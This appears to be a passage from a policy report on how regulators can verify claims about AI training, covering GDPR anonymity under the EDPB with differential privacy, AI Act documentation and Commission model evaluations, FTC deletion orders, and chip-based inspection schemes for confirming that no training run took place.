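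The authorities may not assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For it to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the model, or obtain it through queries, must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The developer has to consider all the means that it or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model, is reasonably likely to use. A public model may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use.

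The EDPB gives differential privacy as an example of a technique that authorities should look for, along with careful selection of sources, removal of personal data before training and methods to reduce overfitting. Whether a developer used it does not by itself decide whether the model is anonymous, and the EDPB names no value of ε. Because the anonymity test applies to each person, a guarantee for single records is not enough. If a patient has ten scans in the data and the guarantee is ε = 2 per scan, the authority should consider the guarantee for the patient, which is ε = 20.

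Even an ε of 2 per patient would leave the authority with a difficult judgment. An insurer that starts with even odds that a particular patient was in the dataset could become up to 88 percent sure that she was. That is hard to call insignificant if all the patients have cancer. The group would have to argue that a real insurer could not get the weights, or would learn much less from them.

The EDPB agrees with the research on privacy audits that testing a model against the best-known attacks shows only whether it withstands those attacks. Authorities should therefore also read the developer's documentation, which should cover the model's theoretical resistance to attack and state who tested it, when, how and with what results. They should also check that the developer built the model as planned, for example by reading reports of code reviews. A zero-knowledge proof or an attestation that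 DP-SGD ran would be unusually strong evidence of this. If the authority cannot confirm that the protections were effective, it can find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### A comparison with and without the record

In July 2026, the EDPB published a draft update to the EU's 2014 guidance on anonymisation. Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or use it to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fails one of these tests needs further analysis but may still turn out to be anonymous.

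For a trained model, inference is usually the main concern. To test whether a conclusion about a person comes from their data, the EDPB suggests removing their records from the original dataset, repeating the anonymisation and trying to draw the same conclusion. If the conclusion can be drawn equally well, it comes from knowledge about the general population and does not count against the anonymised data. Differential privacy makes the same comparison, so it does not treat what a study linking smoking to cancer reveals about smokers in general as a privacy loss.

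Differential privacy sets a numerical limit, ε, on how much change is tolerated, while the draft's test is only whether the inference works "in the same way". Because training is random, applying the EDPB's test by experiment would take many runs of each kind, as in a privacy audit. A proof of differential privacy limits the difference without those runs, but only an ε close to 0 would make the two cases nearly identical.

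Under the draft, an attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person, and a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. A procedure that publishes one random patient's file satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0.00001, but it would fail the draft's test. The draft makes an exception for lucky guesses, so an attack that infers many salaries and gets only one right does not count if the attacker cannot tell which one is right.

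Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. A model may be anonymous for a clinic that buys it but still be personal data for the hospital group, which has the original records. Developers can assess what each party could realistically do, or take a more cautious approach that ignores differences between parties. Differential privacy fits the cautious approach because it assumes an attacker who may know every other record. Under the first approach, a group with a larger ε could still argue that tight control over access makes identification unlikely. It should then repeat the assessment from time to time, because test results go out of date as attacks improve and more outside data becomes available. A valid bound on ε still holds against future attacks.

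The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that the draft does not tell developers when to use differential privacy or give them a ready-made way to demonstrate that an AI model is safe. The group's certificate would be one argument in a case-by-case assessment under both the draft and the 2024 opinion.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. These rules would not cover the hospital group's diagnostic model, but they could cover a base model that the group adapted. Most of the evidence about training comes from the provider itself.

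| Duty or power | What it covers | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Main datasets and most heavily scraped websites | The provider's statement |
| Technical documentation | Training process, origin of the data, computation used | The provider's statement |
| Request for information | The documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance | The provider's answers |
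| Evaluation | The model, possibly including its weights and source code | The Commission's own tests |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the provider to name its large public datasets, describe its other sources, and, for scraped text, list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content taken. The provider gives the amount of data only in very broad ranges and does not have to disclose the exact mix.

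The Commission expects providers to complete the summary accurately and in good faith. Its AI Office can check whether they have filled in the template correctly, and can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it will not check whether a provider used a specific work. A novelist whose website is not on the list can ask the provider whether it scraped the site. The Commission recommends that providers answer, but does not require them to. She could get a better answer from a searchable training record like Liu and Sharma's, at least for exact copies of her text.

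Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish them already applied to new models, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 for models released before the duty began. The paper also developed 242 measures of a summary's quality, covering matters such as clarity and completeness. These can reveal that a summary is vague or incomplete, but nobody can confirm that it is true without seeing the training data.

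The technical documentation is more detailed. Under Annex XI of the Act, it covers the type and origin of the data, how the provider obtained and filtered it, the number of data points, the computation used and the training time. Article 53 requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date and supply it to the AI Office on request. Aguirre and Millet warn that competition gives developers a reason to under-report how much training went into a model. Providers face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, as the law firm Orrick (2024) notes, but fines deter lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie.

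Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine the models themselves. Article 92 allows an evaluation if the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate serious risks that a powerful model could pose across the EU. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the servers that host the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which helps keep test questions secret. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in at least the past 12 months. This addresses Policharla's complaint about auditors paid by the companies they audit.

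These powers are well suited to outcome claims, since the Commission could choose fresh test cases and see how the model performs. They help much less with claims about training, because even full access to the weights cannot confirm a value of ε or show that the provider left a particular record out of the training data. The regulation's examples of access do not include training data or logs from the run, but the list is not exhaustive, and under Article 91 the Commission can request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. It could therefore ask for documentation of the training run, but it would need replay or a proof to check that the documentation was genuine.

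### Privacy promises in the United States

In the US, which has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A privacy promise is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company didn't intend to mislead. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and must have whatever kind of evidence it says or implies it has. NIST's guidelines on differential privacy are voluntary, but they could help establish what a careful company would have checked.

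A company that advertised ε = 2 would therefore need both a correct calculation and good reason to believe that its code added the noise. If it had the same bug as Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, its claim would be false even if the mistake was honest. Privacy audits are more useful here than under the GDPR, because the FTC can use a failed audit to show that a claim was false, whereas a developer cannot prove anonymity by passing one. The FTC generally has no authority over non-profit hospitals, although state attorneys general enforce similar laws.

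The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, it finalised an order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, used some of the photos to develop its technology, and broke its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data of users who had not consented, and any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with users' biometric information.

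The order required Everalbum to send the FTC written statements confirming the deletions, keep records, file a compliance report under penalty of perjury and answer further questions from the FTC. It did not require a technical demonstration that the models were gone or that the company had identified all of them. Because this was a settlement, no court considered whether stronger evidence was necessary.

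Such an order is simpler to carry out than removing one person's influence from a model, because the company deletes the whole model. But the company still has to know which models it trained on the data, and complete training records would help with that. Certified removal would probably not satisfy an order with this wording, because the company would still have developed the model partly with the photos, even if it later removed their influence.

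### Proving that no training took place

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and that smaller-scale research would continue. A proof that some other run was small and followed all the rules could not confirm the delay, because even a complete training record covers only one run, and the company might have been training the next model on other machines at the same time.

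An outsider would instead have to account for all the computing power that could have done the training. In Shavit's 2023 proposal, inspectors would rule out a forbidden run partly by establishing what the chips were used for. They would pick chips at random, and the owner would have to match the hashes of weights saved by each chip's firmware to the training transcripts of permitted runs. Governments would also track specialised AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

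Random inspection works because large runs use many chips. Suppose a developer secretly uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for a training run, and inspecting any one of those 5,000 would reveal the run. Inspectors who check 100 chips at random have a 99.4 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If the run used only 100 chips, the chance would be about 10 percent.

Shavit's system was meant to withstand even government hackers, but much of what it would need is still missing. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find or upgrade them. The firmware has to report accurately while the owner has possession of the chip, but researchers with physical access have since extracted the signing keys from other protected processors. Matching hashes to transcripts requires a reliable form of proof-of-learning,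 which nobody has yet built. The system also does not cover small training runs or consumer hardware.

Later proposals rely less on the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose combining security features in chips with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that one failure would not defeat the whole system. They acknowledge that some of the technology does not exist yet or still needs thorough testing. The auditor would control the traffic recorder that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, but a working prototype is still years away, and the recorder could monitor only the machines it was connected to.

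Anthropic's promise is also hard to verify because its research would continue during the six weeks, and for now outsiders have to trust the company about the delay. Its chips would still be in use, so inspectors would need a rule for telling permitted experiments from the start of pretraining. The simplest rule would limit the computation used per run, but inspectors would have to add up runs that continue from one another's weights. If the company rents chips, the cloud providers would have to open their records too.

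### Should the law require formal evidence?

Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, argues that regulation needs stronger guarantees than testing can provide. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, but for properties such as fairness, the best available evidence is often that somebody tried a few attacks and found no problem. Szyller argues that without formal guarantees, the assessment "becomes a checkbox exercise". Testing relies on the assumption that the tester is the best attacker, but future attackers will be better. Szyller would accept even a weak formal bound, because a large leak of known size is better than an unlimited one.

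Aguirre and Millet similarly conclude that, without technical evidence, many of the new transparency requirements for documentation "will remain more declarative than really enforceable". Millet's company, Mithril Security, sells secure hardware systems of the kind they recommend, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the public summaries support their argument, because the AI Office will not check whether a specific work was in the training data.

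The opposing worry is that a certificate will persuade people of more than it proves. Luck and colleagues raise it about models that have valid proofs but whose providers chose the training data to suit the audit. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini raise it about models that are called private when only the last stage of their training was private. Szyller partly agrees, and calls what trusted hardware produces from bad data "attested garbage". If the law required a certificate without also requiring evidence of where the data came from, the certificate could become just a more expensive formality.

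Another objection is that large companies can afford proofs that small ones cannot. Even for the public summary, a much lighter duty, the European Commission lets small companies list only the top 5 percent of scraped domains, or the top 1,000, to keep the burden proportionate. Shavit likewise treats low compliance costs as a condition for any practical monitoring system.

The strength of this objection depends on the method. At present, requiring developers to prove every training step in zero knowledge would rule out large models for everyone, and small developers would struggle even with simple ones. Many more companies could afford spot checks by trusted hardware, but lawmakers who chose these to protect small firms would have to accept weaker evidence.
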